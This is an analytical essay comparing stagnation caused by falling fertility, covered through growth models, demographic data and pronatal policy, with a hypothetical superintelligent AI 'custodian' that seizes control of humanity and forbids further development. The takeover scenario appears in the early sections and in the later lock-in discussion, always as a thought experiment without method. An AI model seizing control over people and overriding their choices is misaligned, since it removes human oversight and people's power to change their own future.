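# Recovering from stagnation: falling fertility compared with a halt enforced by AI

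## What are the two kinds of stagnation?

In writing about the long-term future, stagnation means that a civilisation survives but stops gaining new knowledge and abilities, or gains them so slowly that a lifetime brings no noticeable change. It need not involve poverty or violence. It could come about in at least two ways. Undirected stagnation could follow from falling fertility. Birth rates in much of the world have dropped below the level that keeps a population steady, and a smaller humanity might find new ideas too slowly to keep advancing, without anyone aiming for the halt or defending it. Stagnation could also be enforced by a very capable AI, which might take control of human affairs, forbid further development and use its power to maintain the ban.

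### A shrinking world and a custodian world

Demographers track births with the total fertility rate, the average number of children a woman would have if she lived through her childbearing years at current birth rates for each age. They calculate it by adding up one year's birth rates for women of each age from fifteen to the late forties. Because the rate describes a single year rather than any actual woman's life, it dips when many women put off having children, even if they later have as many as their mothers did. Replacement fertility is the rate at which each generation is as large as the last. Where mortality is low, it is about 2.05 to 2.1 children per woman, a little above two because slightly more than half of babies are boys and some girls die before they can have children.

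Suppose the fertility rate settles at 1.5 everywhere and stays there. Each generation is then about 71 per cent as large as the one before (1.5 divided by 2.1). After ten generations, or about three centuries, yearly births have fallen to about 3.5 per cent of their original number. The total population starts to fall later than births do, because a population with many young adults can keep growing for decades after fertility falls.

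Life in this world of shrinking population can be good, with effective medicine, plentiful housing and no wars. But the average age is high, much of the workforce cares for the old, and few young people become researchers. If the supply of new ideas depends on how many people look for them, research slows and eventually almost stops. This happens without any government ordering it, and people remain legally free to have large families and found research institutes.

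In the other world, the custodian is a superintelligent AI, far more capable than any human at practically every intellectual task. It keeps humans alive by supplying food, medical care and safety, and it controls what they may develop or change. People make music, raise families, play sport and study history, but they may not build new kinds of machine, alter human biology or settle other planets, and the custodian can stop anyone who tries. The birth rate may be high, since the halt does not depend on the number of people.

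The custodian world is hypothetical, since no such system exists. Another assumption is that the custodian keeps people alive. Great capability does not imply that an AI in control of humanity would preserve it, let alone make it comfortable. If it did not, humanity would go extinct and there would be no stagnant society to compare.

*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, would make it feasible, though not necessarily likely, for institutions to pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years. The paper mentions a general halt to technological and social progress as an extreme way to keep those goals from drifting, because a society in which nothing new happens would rarely face situations that its original values don't cover. The argument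 assumes AI of about human ability rather than a superintelligence that seizes power, and the claim about millions of years also assumes that a large majority of the world's economic and military powers agree to set up the institution.

### Permanent stagnation as an existential risk

Both worlds have a place in the literature on existential risk, the risk that intelligent life from Earth dies out early or permanently loses most of its potential. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, separates four classes of such risk:

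- human extinction, before humanity has reached technological maturity;
- permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity;
- flawed realisation, in which humanity does reach maturity, but in a dismal form that nobody can put right;
- subsequent ruination, in which humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them for good.

Technological maturity means productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible level. Bostrom's examples of what a mature civilisation could do include settling space with self-replicating probes, redesigning human biology and running whole minds on computers. The present world is far from mature by that standard, so a civilisation could rise well above today's level and still count as stagnant if it stopped before reaching maturity.

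He divides permanent stagnation into three kinds. In unrecovered collapse, humanity loses much of its present economic and technological capability and never regains it. In plateauing, progress flattens out, perhaps somewhat above the present level. In recurrent collapse, breakdown and rebuilding repeat endlessly.

Bostrom treats stagnation as comparable in seriousness to extinction, even if it leaves a planet of comfortable people, because of how much future life would be forgone. A population of a billion on Earth for another billion years would live a total of 10¹⁸ years. His lower bound for the years of biological human life that the accessible universe could support is 10³⁴. The comparison depends on a moral assumption, which he presents as a simplification, that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up across people, and that it does not matter when they live or whether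 they exist yet. Readers who reject this assumption have less reason to rank comfortable stagnation beside extinction.

Bostrom also comments on the plausibility of collapse and plateauing, and these comments bear more directly on falling fertility and AI custody than his definitions do. He writes that even after a complete breakdown of global civilisation, such as a nuclear war might cause, one would expect people to rebuild eventually, so anyone who proposes a permanent collapse needs to explain why recovery would not occur. Rapid social and technological change makes a plateau look less imminent, he writes, but one can construct scenarios for it, such as a stable global regime that blocks further technological change.

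A world with a shrinking population is on a plateau, or in a slow unrecovered collapse if whole industries disappear along with the people who knew how to run them. Bostrom asks for an explanation of failed recovery only in the case of collapse, but a plateau that nobody is enforcing needs one just as much. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a thousand-year halt would last only a millionth of that time. Anyone who argues that low fertility leads to permanent stagnation therefore has to explain why no group ever returns to larger families, why no institution ever finds a way to do more research with fewer people, and why no discovery ever changes the conditions that caused the halt.

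In the custodian world, recovery fails because the custodian prevents it. Anyone who argues that this could happen has to explain how an AI could acquire such control and keep it.

The custodian world fits Bostrom's scheme less neatly than his remark about a stable regime suggests. He uses "humanity" to mean all intelligent life that originates on Earth, which would presumably include an AI that humans built. If the custodian mastered technology itself while keeping humans at their old level, humanity in this broad sense would have reached maturity, and the case would count as flawed realisation rather than permanent stagnation. It would be an existential catastrophe either way, and Bostrom says that permanently preventing the transformation of human biology might be one by itself. The label makes no practical difference to the people under custody, because their own development has stopped.

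### Where the two worlds fall among Ord's dystopias

In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes by the kind of future that becomes fixed: one without humans, one without civilisation, or an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but locked into a terrible form, "with little or no value". He divides unrecoverable dystopias by how far the people living in them want them. In an undesired dystopia, people do not want the world they have, but the structure of their society makes it almost impossible to coordinate a change. In an enforced dystopia, a small group wants that world and imposes it on the rest. In a desired dystopia, the inhabitants support their world but are mistaken, because it falls far short of what they could have achieved.

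The shrinking world comes closest to the undesired type. The EA Forum's entry *Dystopia* illustrates that type with a thought experiment by the writer Scott Alexander, in which everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who breaks the rules. Everyone hates the system, and everyone obeys it. In the shrinking world, too, people's separate choices add up to a result that few of them would have picked. But if this is a trap, it is much weaker than Alexander's, because nobody is punished for choosing differently. A couple can have four children, or a town can pay for a laboratory, without breaking a rule or facing retaliation.

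The custodian world looks like an enforced dystopia with an AI in place of the small group, but whether it counts as one depends on the inhabitants' opinions. Over generations, the custodian might raise people who never miss what they lack. If most of them came to favour the arrangement, it would become a desired dystopia under Ord's scheme, even though the custodian had as much power over them as before. Enforced stagnation is a different idea, because a halt qualifies if an agent intends and maintains it, whether or not anyone objects.

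Either world might be pleasant and still be a "dystopia" in the EA Forum entry's sense, which is a civilisation that lacks most of the value it might have had. Whether the word applies therefore depends on moral theory. A classical utilitarian could apply it to a world in which everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, since far better experiences were attainable. Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering could see little wrong with that world. Ord does not require misery for an existential catastrophe. In a passage quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes*, he says that irrevocably giving up further technological progress would count as one if humanity's potential greatly exceeds its present state.

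### Two meanings of lock-in

These definitions depend heavily on words such as "irrevocably" and "unrecoverable", which writers explain in different ways. For Ord, lock-in happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future become almost impossible to change. That matches ordinary speech but doesn't specify who would find change almost impossible.

The inhabitants of the custodian world have no power to lift the ban, but the custodian could easily lift it. In the shrinking world, no single person can raise the planet's birth rate, but billions of people acting together could, and nobody would stop them. Calling both situations "almost impossible to change" hides this difference in who has the power to change them. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* makes a similar criticism of definitions that emphasize whether a society can leave a state. Such definitions miss the case in which powerful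 agents shape society in a certain way and keep choosing to maintain it.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman avoid the problem by defining lock-in through uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, when far fewer outcomes still have a serious chance. The uncertainty is that of a hyper-informed observer who has watched the histories of millions of similar civilisations but still has to treat things like the weather as random. Human extinction is one of their examples of lock-in. Another, which involves no ruler, is independent groups setting out to colonise space in different directions, which puts global coordination permanently out of reach.

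That example matters for the shrinking world because it shows that an undirected process can also produce lock-in. If the hyper-informed observer saw civilisations with low fertility stay small and static nearly every time, the stagnation would be locked in, even though no one had enforced it or forbidden anyone to end it. A custodian's takeover would probably have a date, but it might be hard to say when a decline in births had locked in stagnation, because there is no obvious moment when recovery stops being a realistic possibility.

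The definition also covers a ruler who could change course but predictably will not. Finnveden and his co-authors note that an institution can be stable against everything except certain people's decisions. For example, if a custodian's ban is stable against everything except the custodian's own decisions, and those decisions are predictable, the ban is locked in.

Lock-in in this sense measures how predictable the future is, not who could alter it. Revisability, as used here, is the degree to which people in a situation, or their descendants, could still change it. A shrinking world and a custodian world might be equally predictable, and so equally locked in, even though only the people in the shrinking world could still change their situation.

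### Living well and being able to change things

Revisability also differs from welfare, which is how well people's lives go for them. Ord gives the example of parents who choose not to educate their child. The child may be perfectly happy at the time, but the choice may have ensured a bad future. He likewise understands humanity's potential as "the set of all possible futures that remain open to us", which *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* quotes from his book. The set includes achievements that nobody has yet invented the means to reach. A civilisation can lose most of these futures without any fall in health, income or happiness. The same essay points out that some existential catastrophes would cause no sudden rise in deaths and no economic damage, and that the people living through them might never recognise them as catastrophes.

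Conversely, people in a poor and quarrelsome society may live badly but still have nearly every future open to them.

Comparisons between the shrinking world and the custodian world tend to confuse welfare with revisability. Someone who pictures the custodian as a jailer and its subjects as wretched may conclude that their world is worse because they suffer, while someone who pictures lonely old people in emptying towns may conclude that the shrinking world is worse. Both judgments are about welfare. To isolate revisability, we have to assume that the average person in each world is equally healthy, lives equally long and finds life equally satisfying, and that neither halt has yet ended. The question is then whether the enforced world would still be worse.

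## How does a shrinking population stall progress, and can growth resume?

Economists who study long-run growth usually trace it to ideas, such as a hardier wheat or a better chip design. Unlike a tractor or a field, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. A large population therefore has an advantage, because more people look for ideas and everyone benefits from each one found. A shrinking population gradually loses that advantage, and how much it loses depends partly on how much effort each new idea takes.

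### The rising cost of new ideas

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) split economic growth into the number of researchers and research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. They found the number of researchers rising and their productivity falling almost everywhere they looked. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years, or grows by around 35 per cent a year.

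In a working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) measured the effort behind those doublings. They added up research spending by semiconductor firms and equipment makers, then divided the total by the wages of highly educated workers to estimate how many researchers it could have hired. That number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at about the same rate, so research productivity fell by the same factor, or 6.8 per cent a year. Counting the industry's relevant spending more narrowly or more broadly gives falls of between 8-fold and 26-fold.

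For the US economy as a whole, they used total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or about 5 per cent a year. At that rate it halves every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace. Research on cotton yields, however, became more productive on one of two measures, and the productivity of some cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s before falling.

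Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, dispute what these figures mean. The economy-wide calculation infers the number of new ideas from productivity growth, so anything that slows growth looks like a fall in research productivity. Fort and colleagues counted patents instead, matching them to census records of US private employers from 1977 to 2021. Patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar rose. A 10 per cent increase in a firm's research spending was associated with 2.6 per cent more patents at the start of the period and 4.8 per cent more near the end. The link between a firm's patenting and its growth in sales per worker didn't weaken, but the growth that patents could not account for declined.

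Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some of the ideas that matter, and the ideas that are hardest to find may be ones that nobody patents. Their objection is still serious, and Bloom and colleagues partly anticipated it when they wrote that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Neither group disputes that US research spending has risen several-fold while growth has stayed roughly flat or slowed. A future society might be able to remove the cause if it is regulation or weak competition, but not if the easier ideas are gone.

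### Jones's model of a declining population

Growth held up in the twentieth century because research effort kept rising. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, asked what happens if the number of people falls instead. In his model everyone both works and occasionally comes up with an idea, and knowledge grows each year at the rate

g = a · N^λ · A^(−β)

The symbols mean the following:

- A is the stock of knowledge, which Jones measures by total factor productivity. With his choice of units, income per person rises in proportion to it.
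- N is the population.
- a is a constant for how good people are at finding ideas.
- λ (lambda) is how strongly extra people speed up discovery. If λ is 1, twice as many people produce twice the growth. If it is below 1, they produce less than twice, perhaps because some duplicate each other's work.
- β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. If β is 3, a doubling of knowledge cuts the growth that the same population can produce to an eighth.

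Now suppose the population shrinks at a steady yearly rate η (eta), so that N = N0 · e^(−ηt) after t years, where N0 is the starting population. Since g is the yearly change in A divided by A, multiplying both sides of the growth equation by A^β gives

A^(β−1) · dA/dt = a · N0^λ · e^(−ληt)

The left side is the rate of change of A^β/β. Integrating both sides from year 0, when knowledge is A0, to year t gives

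A^β − A0^β = (β · a · N0^λ / (λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληt))

The growth rate in year 0, g0, equals a · N0^λ · A0^(−β). Dividing through by A0^β therefore gives

(A/A0)^β = 1 + (β · g0 / (λη)) · (1 − e^(−ληt))

As time passes, e^(−ληt) shrinks towards zero, and knowledge approaches a ceiling:

A* = A0 · (1 + β · g0 / (λη))^(1/β)

The ceiling exists because a steadily shrinking population can do only a finite amount of searching. If the population declines by 0.5 per cent a year, all its future years of life add up to what the starting population would live in 200 years if its size stayed constant.

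With β = 3, λ = 1, starting growth of 1 per cent a year and a population decline of 0.5 per cent a year, the bracket is 1 + 3 × 0.01/0.005 = 7, and the cube root of 7 is about 1.91. Knowledge and income per person therefore level off at about 1.9 times their starting levels.

These values are close to Jones's own. He uses the research-productivity estimates to set either β at about 3 with λ at 1, or β at about 2 with λ at 3/4. He illustrates the ceiling with a faster population decline, 1 per cent a year, and finds that income ends 60 to 90 per cent above its starting level. The slower decline of 0.5 per cent comes from later in his paper, where he bases it on recent fertility in Europe, Japan and the United States. With that decline, his second pair of values gives a ceiling of about 2.5 times the starting level.

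Jones also reports that knowledge takes between 85 and 133 years to get halfway to its ceiling. His text implies that these times apply to a population decline of 1 per cent a year, but his formula gives them only for a decline of 0.5 per cent. At 1 per cent, it gives between about 49 and 73 years.

All such numbers are rough. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), a survey of methods, says that accurate estimates of the returns to research can be complicated to obtain. But a population that keeps shrinking at a steady rate reaches a ceiling on knowledge even if ideas don't get harder to find. If β is zero, as in an older family of growth models, the formula becomes A0 · e^(g0/η), and knowledge in the example stops at 7.4 times its starting level. The dispute over research productivity therefore affects only how high the ceiling is.

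Jones argues that a shrinking population would not keep raising the amount of machinery and buildings per person, because this capital wears out by 3 to 5 per cent a year or more, while populations shrink by perhaps 1 per cent or less.

### Restarting after three centuries

Suppose the decline in the example lasts 300 years. The population is then 22 per cent of its original size, and knowledge has reached 1.78 times its starting level, which is 93 per cent of the ceiling. Growth has slowed to about 0.04 per cent a year, which few people would notice because it adds only about 3 per cent to income over an eighty-year life.

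Much of this slowdown would have happened without any fall in population. If the population had stayed constant for those 300 years, growth would still have dropped from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent because ideas get harder to find, and knowledge would have reached 2.15 times its starting level. The larger difference appears in the long run. Jones stresses that knowledge keeps growing without limit under a constant population, though ever more slowly, whereas under a shrinking one it never rises above a fixed level.

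If the population grows at a yearly rate n after the 300 years, the recovery follows from Jones's equation for the inverse of the growth rate, x = 1/g. Each year x changes by β − λnx, so x tends to β/(λn) and growth tends to λn/β. The values in the example give the following results.

| Yearly population growth after the restart | Growth of knowledge after 100 years | After 300 years | Long-run rate | Years until knowledge doubles |
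|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (population steady) | 0.035% | 0.029% | falls towards 0 | about 5,900 |
| 0.5% | 0.056% | 0.097% | 0.17% | about 680 |
| 1% | 0.089% | 0.24% | 0.33% | about 410 |

Nothing in the model prevents growth from resuming. Knowledge stays at the level it had reached, each additional person contributes again, and there is no penalty for having stagnated. Even if the population only stops shrinking, knowledge will eventually pass its old ceiling.

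But recovery is very slow. If the population grows by 0.5 per cent a year, it takes 300 years to regain its original size. Even then, progress is only about a tenth as fast as before the decline, because the easier discoveries have already been made. By the time knowledge has doubled, the population is nearly seven times its original size.

To bring long-run growth back to 1 per cent, the population would have to grow by 3 per cent a year, doubling about every 23 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds the same proportional relationship between the two rates and notes that human biology limits how fast the population, and therefore the economy, can grow in such models. Space and resources would also limit population growth if people stayed on Earth. A civilisation that depends on human researchers could therefore return to rapid growth only temporarily.

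Steady population decline also can't produce a plateau that lasts as long as Earth is habitable. A population of eight billion that shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year falls to a million in about 1,800 years and to its last member in about 4,600. Jones calls his result the "Empty Planet" because living standards level off while the people disappear. Humanity dies out unless births eventually recover at least enough to hold the population steady.

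### The delay trap

The restart assumes that people eventually choose larger families, and Jones also modelled that choice. In this version, people divide their time between earning and raising children, and they care about their own consumption and about having descendants. They don't consider that their children may have ideas that benefit strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone, including their own descendants.

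Jones compares their choices with those of an imaginary planner who maximises the welfare of a representative family line and does count those ideas. He sets β at 2 and λ at 0.75, and assumes that families left to themselves spend an eighth of their time on children and that the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. The planner would have them spend 46 per cent, and eventually the population would grow by 1.16 per cent a year and income per person by 0.43 per cent, indefinitely.

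That is the best policy only if society adopts it early enough. After a long decline, the planner's best policy leads to the Empty Planet. The planner values an additional person both as a descendant and as a source of ideas. When knowledge is large and the population small, new ideas add almost nothing in proportion to existing knowledge, so the second reason fades. That leaves only the families' own reasons for having children, which are by assumption too weak to keep the population from shrinking.

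In Jones's calibration, the switch comes when productivity growth falls below about 0.1 per cent a year. From a starting rate of 1 per cent, his equation implies that this takes about 240 years. With β = 3 and λ = 1, as in the example above, and Jones's other values unchanged, the threshold is lower, at about 0.07 per cent, but society reaches it sooner, after about 220 years. A society that waited 300 years would be too late in both cases. After the threshold, the planner would still let the population grow for a while, but too slowly to revive progress. Once the best rate of population growth turns negative, income per person rises by only another 31 per cent before it levels off.

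This result implies that a stagnant society in Jones's model might fully understand what it was losing and still decide not to raise its birth rate, because the burden of raising more children is immediate and the extra growth is small and slow to arrive. This undermines the argument that understanding the loss would surely prompt it to act. The stagnation could then be predictable enough to count as locked in.

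Still, people in the trap can restart growth, even if a planner would no longer judge it worthwhile. If enough couples have large families from year 300 onwards, growth picks up as in the table. The trap also depends on people's desire for children staying as weak as it was when the decline began. If they came to want larger families for their own sake, enough for the population to grow without any policy, the Empty Planet would no longer be a possible outcome in the model. Tastes may well change over three centuries, and Jones mentions that evolution could favour groups with high fertility.

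The best policy also depends on the planner's values. Jones points out that economists have no single definition of the best policy when the policy determines who will exist. His planner judges policies by the welfare of one generation's family line and discounts the future by 1.1 per cent a year. A planner who also gave weight to each later generation in its own right would generally want more births. But when Jones assumes that extra consumption loses its value more quickly as people get richer, and keeps his other parameters the same, the best policy leads to the Empty Planet however early society adopts it.

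The claim that people can escape undirected stagnation therefore holds only in a weaker form. They can end it as long as enough of them are alive. After two or three centuries, though, the promise of renewed progress might no longer be a sufficient reason to do so, and people would need some other motive to have more children.

### Do only people find ideas, and does knowledge last?

Jones's equation ties discovery to the number of people, but societies can also change the share of people who do research. US research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while the population has less than tripled. A shrinking society could also move more of its people into research for a time. In the example, a one-off reform that multiplied research effort by ten at the start of the decline would raise the ceiling from 1.9 to about 3.9 times the starting level of knowledge. There would still be a ceiling,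 because a society cannot put more than its whole population to work on research.

Better education has a similar limit. Jones argues that it could make up for a shrinking population indefinitely only if the same sixteen years of schooling made each generation more able than the last by a constant percentage. He knows of no evidence for this in data on individuals.

Some growth models are more optimistic. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) also treats population growth as the fundamental driver of long-run growth, but gives research and capital a larger role in transmitting its effects. In that model, productivity and output can outpace a declining population if the research channel is strong enough. The model leaves open the empirical question of whether it is.

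A source of ideas that didn't shrink with the population would make more difference than any of these. For example, if AI contributed even a small constant amount of research effort, knowledge would keep growing without limit, though more and more slowly unless that contribution also grew.

Assuming that everyone finds ideas during ordinary work may make recovery look too easy. In Paul Romer's 1990 growth model, which Jones discusses, research is a separate activity that people undertake only if it is profitable. A small population provides a small market, and research stops if the market falls below a certain size. If the model is right, even a steady population could have no economic growth, and progress would resume only once the market had grown large enough to make research profitable again.

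Jones also assumes that knowledge never disappears. He notes that some civilisations lost fundamental ideas as they declined, and that steady losses in a shrinking population would make living standards fall. If people in the example forget 0.1 per cent of what they know each year, knowledge peaks at roughly 1.5 times its starting level after about 220 years and falls back to where it began after about 860 years.

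Forgetting also limits what a steady population can achieve. If nothing were forgotten, even a small population would eventually pass the old ceiling. With forgetting, knowledge stops growing once discoveries only replace what people forget, so a population that stabilised at 22 per cent of its original size would settle at about 1.3 times the original level of knowledge. Further progress would require the population to grow again or each person to find more ideas. If the population did grow, the model gives the same long-run rate of progress as before, λn/β, because a society that has forgotten things finds its next ideas more easily.

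## Could birth rates recover?

In Jones's model, a stagnant society can make lasting progress again if its population grows. That would require average fertility to rise above replacement and stay there for generations, because a short baby boom would only delay the decline.

### Fertility in 2025 and 2026

Women worldwide were having 2.3 children on average in 2024, down from 3.3 around 1990, according to the United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024). *Human Extinction A Demographic Perspective* (2025) gives estimates from 2.2 to 2.29. All of these are above 2.1, the usual figure for replacement, but higher mortality in poor countries puts the global replacement rate nearer 2.2. *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026) describes a new paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, which concludes that humanity is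 now probably below replacement for the first time.

The UN expects this to happen later. Its central projection has the world population rising from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then falling to 10.2 billion by 2100 (United Nations, 2024). According to [Re]Group's *The Swing Voters of Multilateralism*, the current projections have global fertility falling below replacement in 2036, and budget cuts have delayed the next edition until 2027.

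Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick expect the world's population to peak at about 9 billion around 2056. Aris reports that they found 37 countries had recently recorded 9.3 per cent fewer births than the UN had projected, so the UN's next projections may well move closer to their view.

The decline has also spread far beyond rich countries. Fernández-Villaverde told Thompson in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think* that the United States has about 1.57 children per woman and Colombia about 1.1. Mexico, Brazil and Thailand also have lower fertility than the United States.

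South Korea has had some of the lowest fertility in the world, but its birth rate is now rising. Births fell to a record low of 230,028 in 2023 and rose to 238,317 in 2024, according to *Korea's birthrate increases for 16th consecutive month in October* (Nam, 2025). By September 2026, monthly births had been higher than a year earlier for 27 months in a row. Births in the first nine months of 2026 rose 14.3 per cent to 218,896, the fastest growth for that period since records began in 1981, according to *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (The Korea Times, 2026).

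Even so, the fertility rate in the third quarter was only 0.90, up from 0.81 a year earlier. If it stayed at 0.9, each generation would be about 43 per cent as large as the one before. Deaths outnumbered births by 15,957 in that quarter, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Births jump at record pace, putting fertility rate back in 0.9 range*.

Korean officials attribute the rise to more marriages, a larger number of people in their thirties and a more positive attitude to having children. Having more people in their thirties raises the number of births but has little effect on the fertility rate. In the third quarter births rose by 12 per cent and the fertility rate by 11 per cent, so nearly all the increase came from women having babies at a higher rate rather than from the size of the generation.

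Some Korean women may be having children they had postponed, in which case the birth rate could fall again once they have caught up. Nobody will know whether women now in their early thirties are having more children over their lifetimes until the late 2030s, when they reach their mid-forties. Marriages, which usually precede births in Korea, fell by 0.8 per cent in the third quarter after ten quarters of growth. Officials say many couples are delaying registration until a new subsidy begins in 2027.

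### Projections to 2445

In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears projected births if low fertility lasted for centuries. They followed the UN's projection to 2100, then assumed every country converges over a few decades on the same low rate. If that rate is 1.66 children per woman, the US rate in 2020, yearly births fall from about 140 million in 2022 to below 20 million in 2345 and below 10 million in 2445.

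They chose the 10 million threshold, which they acknowledge is arbitrary, to represent a world in which a complex economy might be hard to sustain. They say the last time so few people were born in a year was around 800 BCE. In this scenario, fewer than 30 billion people would be born from now on, compared with about 120 billion so far.

The exact fertility rate affects how long people have to reverse the decline, although Geruso and Spears argue that it matters little because any rate well below two leads to a small population within centuries. Births fall below 10 million in 2280 if fertility settles at 1.2, in 2345 at 1.5, and in 2660 at 1.8. A rise from 1.66 to 1.8 would not stop the decline, but it would give later generations another 215 years to reverse it.

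Geruso and Spears present the calculation to show how quickly humanity could become small. It is not a forecast that fertility will stay at 1.66, and they say they don't expect the trend to continue down to the last couple.

### No rebound in 27 countries

Geruso and Spears draw their evidence that low fertility might persist mainly from completed cohort fertility, the average number of children that women born in the same year have had by the end of their childbearing years. It takes decades to measure, but postponed births can't distort it. They looked at countries with reliable records for women born since 1950. The average had fallen below 1.9 at some point in 27 of these countries, and it had not since risen above two in any of the 27. It is now 1.8 in Canada, 1.7 in Scotland, 1.5 in Taiwan and 1.4 in Japan.

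In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), Geruso and Spears again report that cohort fertility has not rebounded where it has fallen low. They conclude that persistently low fertility is a likely but uncertain future for the world.

The record is good evidence that fertility does not automatically return to two children per woman. Many people assume that it will, perhaps because a stable population seems natural. But the average is only the result of couples choosing the size of their own families. If some force pulled it back to replacement within a few decades, fertility should have recovered in at least a few of the 27 countries.

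The lack of any rebound in the 27 countries is much weaker evidence about later centuries, because women born since 1950 who have already finished having children span only about one generation. If each country had an independent 10 per cent chance of rebounding in that time, the chance of seeing no rebound in any of them would be about 6 per cent (0.9²⁷), which is low but not negligible. Yet a country with a 10 per cent chance in every generation would have a nearly 80 per cent chance of at least one rebound in the fifteen or so generations before 2445, though the rebound might not last.

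The countries are also not independent cases, because they share contraceptives, long schooling, paid work for women and much of their popular culture. The record may be closer to a single experiment on modern life than to 27 separate ones. If so, we could not infer from it what people would choose after those conditions had changed.

### Can anyone forecast births in 2300?

According to Geruso and Spears, the statisticians Adrian Raftery and Hana Ševčíková estimate a 90 per cent chance that global fertility will stay below replacement through 2300, with a median of 1.72 children per woman in that year. That leaves a 10 per cent chance of recovery within the period, and the estimate does not cover later centuries.

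In *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, a review of Geruso and Spears's later book, Karpf argues that they put far too much confidence in this estimate. He knows of no economist's hundred-year prediction that has held up, and he considers forecasts of social behaviour that far ahead to be futurism rather than social science.

Geruso and Spears defend demographers' record, noting that the UN's 1968 projection of the population in 2000 was wrong by only 4.6 per cent, and its 1990 projection for 2025 by 3.6 per cent. But these projections were accurate largely because most of the people alive at the end of a thirty-year projection, and most of their parents, are alive at the start. Births are harder to predict. Thompson notes that UN demographers had projected about 350,000 births in South Korea in 2023, but the actual number was 230,000. A forecast for 2300 depends on the choices of people whose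 great-grandparents have not been born.

Karpf's doubts apply equally to confident predictions of recovery. He imagines the year 2175, when the population has fallen from 10 billion to about 4 billion and there are far more buildings than people need. He writes that it is at least plausible that people would respond to the extra space by having slightly more children. Fernández-Villaverde counts expensive housing among the causes of low fertility but ranks it behind changing social norms, the growth of service jobs and the rising cost of education. Japan's fertility has been below replacement for about fifty years, with no sign of a force that would restore it.

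Karpf also argues that low fertility, unlike climate change, has no destructive feedback loop, so having few babies today does not prevent later generations from choosing larger families. Some demographers think there is such a loop.

### The low-fertility trap

The demographers Wolfgang Lutz, Vegard Skirbekk and Maria Rita Testa proposed the low-fertility-trap hypothesis in 2006. They suggested that once fertility has been very low for long enough, often taken to mean below about 1.5, three processes make it hard to raise:

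- Fewer births now mean fewer potential mothers later, so the number of births keeps falling even if each woman has as many children as before.
- Young people who grow up among small families come to regard small families as ideal.
- An ageing society places heavier burdens on young workers, who then expect to earn less than they had hoped and put off having children.

The shortage of mothers reduces births without lowering the fertility rate, and larger families would eventually end the shortage. The changes in ideals and expected incomes are more serious because they could keep the fertility rate down.

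Thompson reports that in one Chinese survey, the share of young women who said they had no desire for children rose from about 5 per cent in 2012 to 47 per cent in 2023. But since this preference changed so much in eleven years, it might change again.

Forecasts suggest that a quick recovery is unlikely where fertility is already very low. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) presents a model, NeuralTFR, trained on data up to 2023. For 44 populations that started below 1.5 children per woman, it forecasts a modest rise on average, but all 44 are still below 1.5 in 2038. In the UN's projections, 35 of them are still below 1.5 that year. These forecasts show low fertility persisting, but they don't establish that a trap causes it.

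South Korea's recovery suggests that even extremely low fertility can rise for more than two years. But a country's fertility rate could rise from 0.8 to 1.4 births per woman and still be in the range where the hypothesis predicts it will get stuck.

### What pronatal policy has achieved

Governments have tried to raise births with cash, childcare, parental leave and sometimes coercion. Geruso and Spears write that such policies have rarely, if ever, produced a large and lasting change in a population's fertility. They add that coercion has wrecked many lives, and that the evidence is unclear on whether fertility would have been much different without it.

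It is easy to overestimate a policy's success when it changes the timing of births but not how many children people have. Suppose a government announces a baby bonus for the next three years, and couples who had planned a child for year five have it in year two. Births and the fertility rate rise, then fall below their old levels because some of the children expected later have already been born. Geruso and Spears conclude in their 2026 paper that pronatal policies can have large effects on annual data without substantially changing the average number of children people have over their lifetimes. The Korean couples who are waiting for the marriage subsidy seem to be responding in much the same way.

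Singapore has spent heavily with little visible result. Its government committed close to S$7 billion (US$5.5 billion) to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, according to Aris, and the country has fewer than 30,000 births a year. That is about S$230,000 per birth, although much of the money presumably goes to families with older children. Fertility fell from 1.24 a decade ago to 0.97 in 2024 and 0.87 in 2025. It might have fallen further without the incentives, but they did not restore it to replacement level.

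More governments are now trying to raise birth rates. In 2024, China introduced new support for births and Russia banned "child-free propaganda" (Weil, 2024, *Replacement Fertility is Neither Natural nor Optimal nor Likely*).

The economist Robin Hanson thinks a government could bring birth rates back up by paying parents enough. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he argues that it could finance the payments with debt. He doubts that elites would accept the consequences, which he expects to include large losses of things they value, such as gender equality, long schooling and late marriage. Nobody has tested payments that large. The record is evidence against the policies governments have tried, but it doesn't show whether some future society would go much further.

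### Recovery by selection

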